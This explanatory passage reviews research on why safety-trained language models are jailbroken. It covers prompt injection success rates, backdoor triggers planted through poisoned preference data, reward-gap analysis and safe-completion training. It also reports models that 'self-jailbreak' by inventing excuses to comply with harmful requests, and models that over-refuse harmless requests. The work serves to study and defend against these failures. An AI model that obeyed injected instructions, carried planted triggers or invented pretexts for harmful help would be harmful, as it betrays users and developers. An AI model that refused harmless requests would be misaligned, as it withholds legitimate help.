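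### Whose instructions count

Harmless requests can create a similar conflict. Suppose a company's system prompt restricts its assistant to questions about cooking, and a user asks for help with a tax return. Developers generally want the company's instruction to take priority, but the model receives both instructions as text in the same sequence, with markers showing who wrote each one. It has to learn from examples what the markers mean and which instruction to follow.

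Both of Wei and colleagues' explanations apply. Training rewards the model for doing what users ask and for obeying the system prompt, and these aims compete when a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. The training examples also cover only some kinds of conflict, so a model that keeps to the cooking rule when a user openly asks it to break the rule may drop it when the request is less direct. A refusal works much like a standing instruction from the developer, and a jailbreak prompt is a user instruction that overrides it.

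Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, face a related conflict when a third party gives them instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page or document contains instructions that neither the company nor the user wrote. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, in which attackers had up to 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed the hidden instructions in 2.3% of cases, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. If attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.16% and 17%. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers.

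The correct decision is unusually clear in such a test because text on a web page has no authority over the model. A company and its user both have some authority, so these rates don't measure how often a model obeys a user over a system prompt. Measuring that would also require a control in which the user doesn't object, since models break instructions even without a conflict, as Chang and colleagues' model did on IFBench.

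### Rating how much a jailbreak matters

A developer can know why a jailbreak works without knowing how urgently to fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave and co-authors complain that developers listen to outside researchers' reports but dispute how severe the problems are and don't guarantee they will act on them. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release.

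In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | A 0 means | A 3 means |
|---|---|---|
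| Capability gain | No help beyond what existing tools already offer | About as much help as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a large budget or special access to find | Anyone can look it up |

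The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that is trivial to find and use therefore rates low if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The Forum took comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then.

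The design resembles an earlier draft that Anthropic published in mid-2026, when it restored access to Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware noted the similarity but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version.

None of the four scores measures how often a jailbreak works, so one that works once in ten attempts could apparently get the same rating as one that works every time, although ease of deployment may capture some of the difference. The ratings also describe a jailbreak's consequences, not its causes. The same gap in safety training would score 0 for capability gain in a model that offers no more hacking help than existing tools, and 3 in a much more capable model that the jailbreak fully unlocks. The Forum compares each jailbreak with what other models and tools can do at the time, so a rating from 2026 may not hold in 2028.

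## Are successful jailbreaks evidence of a wrong reward?

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation can each produce a jailbreak without any error in the reward. But Xie and colleagues argue that reward errors are the main reason safety-trained models remain vulnerable. In their account, a jailbreak prompt is one for which the reward is higher for a harmful response than for a harmless one.

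There is a good case that successful jailbreaks are evidence of a wrong reward. Reward models learn from noisy human judgements and must score responses to prompts unlike any they were trained on. Xie and colleagues cite tests in which reward models picked the better of two subtly different responses less than 80% of the time. If a reward model scores answering highest for some wordings of a harmful request, a policy that follows the reward faithfully will answer those wordings. This would also explain why so many unrelated tricks work, since each would only need to produce a prompt on which the reward is wrong.

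### A gap that comes from behaviour

Outsiders can rarely examine the reward that developers used, so Xie and colleagues use the implicit reward, the log of how much more likely a response became during training. For a prompt $x$, a harmless response $y^+$ and a harmful response $y^-$, they define the reward gap as

$$G(x) = \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

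The gap is positive if training made the harmless response more likely relative to the harmful one, and negative if it did the opposite. Xie and colleagues call the reward misspecified at a prompt where the gap is negative. They also treat a gap close to zero as a sign of misspecification, which is looser than their definition.

To check whether the gap identifies dangerous prompts, Xie and colleagues needed prompts that were certain to make a model misbehave. They used five versions of Llama 2 7B, each of which other researchers had given a different trigger, a piece of text that makes the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They took a model's response to a request without its trigger as the harmless response, and its response with the trigger as the harmful one. They then calculated the gap between the two responses for different versions of the prompt.

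The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts with no trigger, about 40% with the other models' triggers, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger.

The 99% shows that the calculation detects a planted fault, but a low figure was very unlikely. The model had generated the harmful response itself for the same prompt, and the reference model had not been trained on the trigger, so the trigger would not have led it to favour that response.

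The lower figures are more informative. Without a trigger, the model had written the supposedly harmless response itself, yet the gap was negative for one prompt in five. Adding another model's trigger doubled that rate, and some models had rates above 50% with certain unrelated triggers. The test reports gaps, not refusals, so it doesn't show whether the unrelated triggers also made the models answer harmful requests more often. If they didn't, many negative gaps are false alarms.

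The test also covers only models whose preference data someone had corrupted. A fair test of the claim about causes would include models that learned the wrong behaviour despite a sound reward, to see whether the gap distinguishes the two groups.

### When the gap and the decision disagree

The gap describes how training changed the model's probabilities, while the model's decision depends on where those probabilities ended up. Rearranging the definition gives the earlier odds formula in logarithms:

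$$\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + G(x).$$

The sign of the gap alone therefore doesn't determine which response is more likely. Here are two invented cases, in which the remaining probability belongs to other responses, such as partial answers:

| Case | Refusal, before and after | Harmful answer, before and after | Reward gap |
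|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but weak | 1% → 10% | 50% → 40% | +2.5 |
| Wrong but harmless so far | 90% → 80% | 5% → 10% | −0.8 |

In the first case, the refusal becomes ten times as likely and the harmful answer 0.8 times as likely, so the gap is $\log 10 - \log 0.8$, or about 2.5. The implicit reward ranks the refusal first, but the model still gives the harmful answer four times as often as it refuses, down from 50 times as often before training. The gap would have had to exceed $\log 50$, or about 3.9, for refusal to become the more common response. A jailbreak can therefore succeed here even though the ranking is correct.

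In the second case, the gap is $\log(80/90) - \log 2$, or about −0.8. The reward is misspecified under Xie and colleagues' definition, but the model still refuses eight times as often as it gives the harmful answer. Someone who tried the prompt once would probably conclude that the safety training had worked.

The first case may have occurred in practice. Xie and colleagues report that for Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with no planted trigger, the gap stayed positive on every test request, even under attack. About 5% of the attacks still succeeded on the first try. The researchers counted any response without a set refusal phrase as a success, so some of these successes may not have been real answers.

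A correct implicit reward can also fail much more badly than in the first case. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can rank every correct response above every incorrect one, by any chosen margin, while the model almost never produces a correct one. The margin only requires correct responses to become more likely than under the reference model by a fixed factor, which need not exceed $e^5$, or about 148, for a margin of 5. If the reference model refuses a prompt it should refuse only once in a million attempts, the trained model could have a margin of 5 and still refuse only about once in 7,000.

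An experiment with Pythia-1B, a small language model, confirmed that a model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to produce them. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. After the model was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, but it produced no valid routes when asked to write one itself.

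### Two histories with the same gap

Even a clearly negative gap doesn't show what went wrong, because the implicit reward is calculated entirely from the behaviour of the finished model and the reference model.

In the earlier example of a harmful request worded as fiction, the reward model scored answering 0.5 above refusing, $\beta$ was 0.5, and refusals fell from 20% to 8%. The implicit reward gap is −1, so the policy followed a wrong reward exactly.

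Now suppose the reward model scores refusing 2 points above answering for every wording of a harmful request, but the training prompts include none worded as fiction. They do include many harmless requests for stories, and training on those makes the language model more willing to answer anything that looks like a story. As before, it ends up refusing harmful requests worded as fiction 8% of the time. The gap calculated from these probabilities is again −1, even though the reward was right.

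Anyone with access to the original reward model could separate the two histories. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the reward model's score for the harmless response minus its score for the harmful one. Then

$$G(x) = \frac{\Delta(x)}{\beta} + e(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the difference between what the policy learned and what the reward called for. For the best possible policy, $e(x)$ is zero. In the first history, the reward contributes −1 and $e(x)$ is zero. In the second, the reward contributes +4 and $e(x)$ is −5. Xie and colleagues' method measures only the sum.

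The distinction matters because a reward model and a policy don't always generalise in the same way from the same comparisons. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward, separate and implicit, on one public preference dataset, starting from the same six language models. The separate reward models were usually more accurate than the implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated responses. The implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

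*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) is less favourable to implicit rewards. It reports that a separate reward model did better when either the prompts or the responses differed from those in training, for instance when training used Reddit posts and the test used news articles. The two studies have conflicting results on unfamiliar prompts, but in both, the two kinds of reward diverge on inputs unlike the training data, and many jailbreak prompts are such inputs.

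Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the implicit reward depends on exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. So the gap for a jailbreak prompt may also depend on which refusal sentence a researcher uses to calculate it.

### Asking the original reward model

A developer could settle the question for a particular jailbreak with the reward model it used in training. The developer would start with a harmful request that the language model refuses when asked plainly and a jailbreak prompt that gets the same request answered. It would then score several refusals and several harmful answers as responses to the jailbreak prompt. With $\beta$ and the reference model's probabilities, it could also calculate how often the best possible policy would refuse.

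| Scores for the jailbreak prompt | What the best policy would do | What the successful jailbreak shows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer higher | Refuse less often than the reference model | The reward was wrong |
| Refusal slightly higher | Refuse more often, but perhaps not usually | The reward was right but too weak |
| Refusal much higher | Usually refuse | The policy did not learn what a sound reward called for |

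The developer should score several harmful answers in case the reward model overscores only a few of them. The developer also has to score them with every reward used in training, which for a recent model may span several stages. For a model trained with DPO, the developer would have to train a separate reward model on the same comparisons, and Razin and colleagues' results suggest that this reward model might generalise differently from the policy.

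Retraining the policy would give stronger evidence than the reward model's scores alone. The developer could keep the reward model fixed, add jailbreak prompts to the policy's training, and check whether the policy then refuses them. If it does, the reward was good enough and the policy had been trained on too few such prompts.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, ran a test close to the scoring experiment, using prompts that ask several questions, only one of them harmful. Four public reward models scored three responses to the same prompt: one that refused everything, one that refused only the harmful question, and one that answered everything. As the number of harmless questions grew, the advantage of both safer responses over answering everything shrank in all four models. Eventually, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything.

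That result doesn't clearly support Xie and colleagues, because refusing everything is also a poor response to a mostly harmless prompt. The best response refuses only the harmful question. Even where the reward models ranked this response above full compliance, its lead kept shrinking, so a correct ranking would have pushed the policy toward it less and less strongly. Kim and colleagues also checked whether the unusual format alone could explain the shrinking lead. With the format fixed, the safer responses kept more of their lead when more of the questions were harmful, so the reward models were responding at least partly to the content.

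However, these were not the reward models used to train the language models in the study. Kim and colleagues consider them reasonable substitutes because both sets of reward models were trained on similar preference data. The substitutes may be enough to show a general trend, but not how the original reward models would have scored the same responses.

The same problem limits Wu and colleagues' jailbreak test. They chose prompts from the highest-rated ones for GPT-4 in a public collection, and most of the ten reward models still ranked refusals higher. This suggests that a prompt can be reputed to jailbreak a language model without misleading most reward models, but it isn't evidence about the reward that trained GPT-4. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeats the benchmark with reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, but the jailbreak part again measures how a reward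 model ranks responses, not what a policy trained on it would do.

Developers that train their own reward models have most of what they need for a direct test. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from Nvidia, describes reward model training data that pairs a safe response to a harmful prompt with an unsafe one. The developers used jailbreak templates to obtain some of the unsafe responses. For harmless prompts, the rejected response is an over-refusal.

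Even when a jailbreak was used to write the rejected response, the training pair may contain only the plain request. The reward model then has to generalise to jailbreak wording, just as the policy does, and it may generalise badly even if every label in its data is correct.

### Poisoned preference data

When researchers corrupt preference data on purpose, they know where the reward should be wrong and can check whether the policy follows it. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) introduced the method used to create the models that Xie and colleagues tested. Rando and Tramèr added a secret trigger to some prompts in a dataset of human preferences and swapped the labels so that the harmful response was marked as better. They then trained a reward model on the data and a Llama 2 policy on that reward.

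This is very close to the deciding experiment because the tested reward model also trained the policy, although the jailbreak was artificial. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer response higher.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger | Did the trigger work on the policy? |
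|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Poisoning just 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy with the trigger to 42.5%. With 4% poisoned, the reward model scored the harmful response higher in about 70% of triggered pairs, but the policy's responses stayed safe, so a wrong ranking was not enough to produce a jailbreak. Between 4% and 5%, the policy's behaviour changed sharply, but the reward model's accuracy barely changed.

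Rando and Tramèr suggest two reasons: more poisoned examples make the reward model more confident in its wrong ranking, and they give the policy more training on prompts with the trigger. A further run supports the second reason. With 3% of the comparisons poisoned, the trigger failed after one pass through the policy's training prompts but worked after two.

The reward stage produced a trigger that worked on new prompts and topics, while imitation training on the same poisoned data didn't, which is good evidence that a wrong reward can cause a general jailbreak. But Rando and Tramèr planted the reward error themselves, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary jailbreaks have the same cause. They also judged the policy by the average score an uncorrupted reward model gave its responses to 224 prompts, not by the number of harmful answers.

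### A wrong reward for one style of request

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, controlled the reward more precisely. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on plain harmful requests and on the same requests rewritten in a particular style. They rewarded full answers to the rewritten requests and penalised answers to the plain ones.

Within 60 training steps, the share of new requests in the rewarded style that received seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82%. Since the researchers set the reward themselves, it almost certainly caused the rise. The model also became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests in a second style, but its willingness barely changed for plain requests or two other kinds of rewording.

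The second style is an example of failed generalisation. The experiment's rule penalised harmful answers outside the rewarded style, so a reward that followed it would have ranked refusals higher in the second style too. The model had no training on harmful requests in that style and generalised from the first. Someone who calculated the reward gap for such a request might well find that it had fallen and wrongly conclude that the reward favoured harmful answers in the second style.

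Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether earlier training in good conduct would protect the model. They first taught some copies a written constitution that included a rule to avoid serious harm. After 60 of the 120 training steps, these copies gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in the rewarded style, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same. The delay was about as long in copies whose constitution left out the rule about harm, so that rule doesn't explain it.

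The researchers rewarded harmful answers when training both the original model and the copies that had already learned the constitution. After this training, the copies reasoned in 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply to the request, compared with 34% for the original model. Someone reading only that reasoning might mistake the effect of the reward for a failure to generalise, in which the model has a sound rule but misjudges where it applies.

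### The reward a model acts on

Xie and colleagues could reply that safety depends on the reward a model acts on. If the model gives someone instructions for a serious crime, it doesn't help the victim that the original reward model would have scored a refusal higher. Xie and colleagues also point out that safety training is usually opaque and has several phases, so the original reward is often unavailable. The implicit reward can at least summarise the combined effect of those phases.

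This is a good defence of using the gap to measure the finished model. The gap shows whether training moved a particular pair of responses in the right direction, which a refusal rate alone does not. If the gap is positive but the model still gives many harmful answers, training helped too little. A negative gap in a model that still refuses often is a sign that training has begun to weaken its tendency to refuse.

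The reply defends the causal claim less convincingly. If every unwanted shift in the model's probabilities counts as reward misspecification, then bad generalisation from a sound reward is misspecification by definition. Saying that misspecification caused the jailbreak then adds little to saying that training shifted the model towards the harmful answer. This explanation also leaves out jailbreaks that succeed despite a positive gap.

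A developer trying to repair the model still needs to know the original cause. If the reward model ranks the harmful answer first, better comparisons could correct it. In the second history of the fiction example, the reward model already scores refusing 2 points higher. The developer could pay for thousands of new comparisons that confirm this ranking and still have a model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests worded as fiction.

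## Which changes to training make refusals more consistent?

Developers can change which responses the reward favours or how a model works through a request before responding. Either change can reduce over-refusal while increasing harmful compliance, or the reverse, so a fair test has to measure both.

### Rewarding a safe response instead of a correct refusal

In 2024 OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards, which split a content policy into clauses and give the model feedback on each one. Written clauses can reduce the error in the preferences because the reward depends less on what a labeller happens to like, but developers still have to decide what the clauses should require. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argued that OpenAI's earlier safety training wrongly taught models to choose between full compliance and refusal based on the user's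 apparent intent.

They illustrate the problem with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained in that way. Given two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance, o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and flatly refused the one that sounded more like a request for instructions. The training makes such inconsistency likely. If the reward switches from favouring an answer to favouring a refusal at some level of suspicion, two wordings of the same request can fall on either side of that level.

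In the first stage of safe-completion training, a reasoning model receives each prompt with the relevant policy and chooses between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. Another model discards unsafe results. The new model then learns to imitate the remaining reasoning and responses, with the policy text removed from the prompts.

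In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores safety, $s$, and another scores helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A response that follows the policy has a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation has 0, and a minor or borderline one falls in between. The helpfulness score is high if the response does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying goals through good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Multiplying the two scores gives 0 to both a useless refusal and a helpful but dangerous answer, whereas adding them would give both 1.

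An invented example shows what this could do for consistency. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1, a safe completion 0.6 and an explained refusal 0.3, and that the last two are perfectly safe. The safety model gives the full answer 0.3 when the request sounds suspicious and 0.5 when it sounds innocent. If the reference model gives all three responses equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives:

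| Response | Reward, suspicious wording | How often | Reward, innocent wording | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.3 | 4.5% | 0.5 | 26% |
| Safe completion | 0.6 | 91% | 0.6 | 70.5% |
| Explained refusal | 0.3 | 4.5% | 0.3 | 3.5% |

The safe completion has the highest reward under both wordings, so it remains the usual response. But the full answer becomes almost six times as common, and it would overtake the safe completion if the full answer's safety score rose above 0.6. The product therefore lowers the reward for a borderline violation without ruling it out. The scheme also needs a helpfulness model that rewards partial answers, which open reward models often rank below other ways of declining.

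OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old version, the model refused if a user seemed to want instructions for something illegal. Under the new one, a response is unsafe if it would make harm significantly easier, so the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. Perceived intent still matters when a user states a plan to cause harm, and the model should then refuse even if the information requested is general.

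### What OpenAI measured

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's, another OpenAI reasoning model. One had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, and everything else was meant to be the same. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides this training.

The prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. Each model responded four times to each one. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into harmless, dual-use (legitimate on the surface but open to misuse) and malicious, judged whether each response broke the policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4. These are the changes from refusal training to safe-completion training:

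| Type of prompt | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5: safety | o3 to GPT-5: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The controlled pair is better evidence about the method. In that pair, safety improved mostly on dual-use prompts, as one would expect. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model did slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, since unsafe responses from the safe-completion models were generally less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, for example, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On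 these prompts, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

The rating scale exaggerates the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts. It gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to a response that adds safety information and 3 to one with useful alternatives. A model that replaces bare refusals with polite redirections will therefore gain a point or two by definition, even if nobody wanted the redirection.

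Over-refusal is harder to judge because the paper reports helpfulness scores for harmless prompts but not a refusal rate. Either fewer needless refusals or better answers would raise those scores.

Human reviewers gave some independent support. OpenAI had three to five people compare each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without showing them its policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses safe and 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful 56% of the time and o3 more helpful 32% of the time. They also preferred the safe-completion models when weighing safety and helpfulness together.

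Still, OpenAI designed the training, wrote the policy, built the automatic graders and chose the prompts, which are private. In describing the controlled experiment, OpenAI doesn't say whether the refusal-trained model used the old policy on wrongdoing or the new one. If it used the old one, some of the difference may come from the policy rather than the reward.

In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give specifications for the innocent-sounding prompt and offered general guidance instead, which is a clear change from o3. But the paper doesn't include GPT-5's response to the other wording, so the example doesn't show whether the wording still affects what the model will answer.

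Instead of training a model to give responses like these, *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shifts the model's hidden states while it writes, first towards refusal and then towards an explanation with alternatives.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

The imitation stage of safe-completion training comes from deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and used for o1 and o3. A model trained this way learns to reason about the written policy before it responds, even though the policy is no longer in the prompt. In principle, this should make the model less likely to refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, because it could notice when a request is more or less harmful than it looks.

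Reasoning has mixed effects on safety. Cisco's attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about half as often with reasoning turned on. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, riskier, mid-sized models safer, and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied how reasoning affects two errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and compared the majority decisions. The decision was the same for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests and the other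 three models more likely to answer both, so no model improved on both errors.

One reason may be that the decision to refuse or answer is largely settled before the reasoning starts. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden state at the first token of its reasoning. In 84 to 95% of comparisons between a prompt the model went on to refuse and one it went on to answer, the classifier ranked the refused prompt higher. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than guessing.

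They then cut each piece of reasoning short at several points and sampled eight final responses from each point. If $q$ is the share of those responses that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q),$$

averaged over the reasoning samples. It is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it equals twice the chance that two responses disagree. After only a fifth of the reasoning, it was below 0.2 in every model, so fewer than about one pair in ten disagreed.

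That alone doesn't prove that the remaining four fifths of the reasoning has no effect, because eight responses could all refuse at the one-fifth mark and all comply at the end. A test of individual sentences partly addresses this. Only 15 to 34% of reasoning samples switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and 71 to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the final decision. Ri and colleagues point out that deciding early isn't a flaw when a request is clear, but a model that rarely changes its decision will also rarely correct a mistake.

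### Opposing rewards for the reasoning and the answer

Kim and Kumar (2026) similarly conclude in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They ran two small Qwen3 models, Olmo3-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B on 1,000 harmful prompts and scored the reasoning and the answers with OpenAI's moderation tool. The reasoning mostly stayed harmless, but when it became harmful, the answer usually did too.

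Their data support this less strongly than Ri and colleagues' experiments do. The prompts were plainly harmful, so a developer would want harmless reasoning followed by a refusal. The reasoning and the answer would also agree if the reasoning had determined the answer.

Their remedy borrows from mathematics, where a model can try a wrong approach, notice the mistake and recover. They wanted a model that could explore the dangerous reading of a request and still respond safely, in the hope that it would then tell harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably. On harmful prompts they therefore set two rewards against each other. With $z$ for the reasoning, $y$ for the answer and $M$ for the highest harm score from the moderation tool,

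$$r_h(z) = \min\big(M(z),\ 0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - M(y).$$

The reward increases with how harmful the reasoning is, up to a limit, and with how safe the answer is. On harmless prompts, the reward is for helpfulness and combines a reward model's score with a judge's penalty for refusals.

At first, Kim and Kumar added $r_h$ and $r_s$ and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

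The training algorithm helps explain why. It samples eight responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token in the response more probable. Suppose there are only two responses, whose perfectly safe answers each earn 1 and whose reasoning earns 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 1.1 and 1.3, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Because the answers earn the same reward, training reinforces the whole second response, including its answer, purely for its more harmful reasoning.

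Leaving out responses whose answers were already fully safe caused the opposite problem, making the reasoning less harmful. The starting model tended to produce safe answers after safe reasoning, so the easiest way to improve the answer was to make the reasoning safer too.

The method that worked calculates one advantage from $r_h$ for the reasoning tokens and another from $r_s$ for the answer tokens. In the two-response example, the reasoning would still have advantages of −1 and +1, but both answers would have an advantage of 0. With this change, the reasoning became moderately more harmful and the answers stayed safe.

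Kim and Kumar called the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model SEAR-1.5B. They combined the share of attacks it resisted, $D$, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered, $C$, into one score:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + C^2}{2}}.$$

SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the version with one combined reward and 0.892 for a version rewarded only for the answer's safety. TARS 7B, an earlier safety-trained model several times larger, scored 0.909.

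This score is a poor choice for a trade-off because it favours models whose two rates are unequal. A model that refused everything would get 0.71, and one with rates of 100% and 80% would beat one with 90% on both. The problem is limited here because neither rate can exceed 100%, so a score of 0.930 means that both were at least 85%. But the lead over the combined reward is only 0.02, and the score doesn't show which error improved. Each model was an average of four training runs, so the comparison is fair, but the variation between such averages is unknown.

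Kim and Kumar defend rewarding harmful reasoning against the objection that it teaches a model unwanted behavior. They argue that only the final answer's safety matters, that the reward for harmful reasoning stops growing at 0.3, and that practice at recovering makes the model harder to attack. When they replaced the start of the reasoning with harmful text from another model, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901 on one set of harmful prompts, compared with 0.869 for the version trained only on answer safety and 0.752 for Qwen3 32B, a model about 20 times larger. SEAR's reasoning also stayed about as relevant to the prompt as that of comparable models, so the model hadn't simply learned to recite toxic text before refusing.

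The test with replaced reasoning is the strongest of these replies, and it fits the success of training on responses that begin to comply and then refuse. The limit of 0.3 is less reassuring, because it was also in place when the combined reward ran out of control. The claim that only the answer matters holds only if nobody reads the reasoning, because instructions for a crime are as usable there as in the answer.

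### Invented motives after training on mathematics

Models that begin reasoning harmfully don't always recover. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models that other developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code, using no harmful material. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 60 to 95%, even without a jailbreak.

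In 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning contained an excuse for complying. When asked to plan the theft of card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Other models wrote that a question was hypothetical, educational or meant for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the excuses resemble those people write into jailbreak prompts.

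The models could still recognise harmful requests. When asked directly, they classified 95 to 99% of the requests as unsafe, and in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal.

To test whether the excuses matter, Yong and Bach took 102 examples from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5 7B. Whenever the model wrote an excuse, they regenerated that sentence until it was no longer an excuse. They compared how the original and replacement sentences changed the model's hidden states. The excuses moved the hidden states towards compliance by 3.1 units and away from perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by at most 0.2. Pushing the hidden states back towards perceived harm after an excuse restored many refusals.

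This shows that excuses change the model's internal state and that the state affects the answer. Yong and Bach don't report how often removing the excuse in the sentence experiment changed the final decision, which would be the most direct test. But they also found that at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B's hidden state already leaned strongly towards compliance, while the original Qwen model's leaned strongly against it. So the maths training may have made the model likely to comply, and the excuse may often have followed from that. Ri and colleagues' findings would be consistent with this.

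Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B, a Qwen-based model, on the same 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety from a public dataset called STAR-1. Its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with little loss in its mathematics and science scores. A Llama model's rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts use jailbreak tactics, the rates fell less, from 90.7% to 19.7% for s1.1-7B and from 94.1% to 24.6% for the Llama model. For the Llama model, the full STAR-1 dataset worked little better than the 50 examples, so the safety data probably lacked variety, since STAR-1 contains plain harmful requests but no disguised ones.

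Excuses didn't disappear either. In about 37% of its safe responses, the retrained model still invented one and then refused anyway.

### The other half of the ledger

Yong and Bach's main tests of the remedy measured harmful answers and problem-solving, so they leave open whether the retrained models refused more harmless requests. Ri and colleagues applied the full STAR-1 dataset and five other published methods to their four models and measured both errors. One of the methods, *ThinkSafe* (2026), trains a model on safe reasoning that the model generated itself. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse, and the second is the share of harmless prompts that it refused:

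| Training | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% / 6.0% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| *ThinkSafe* | 30.9% / 44.6% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
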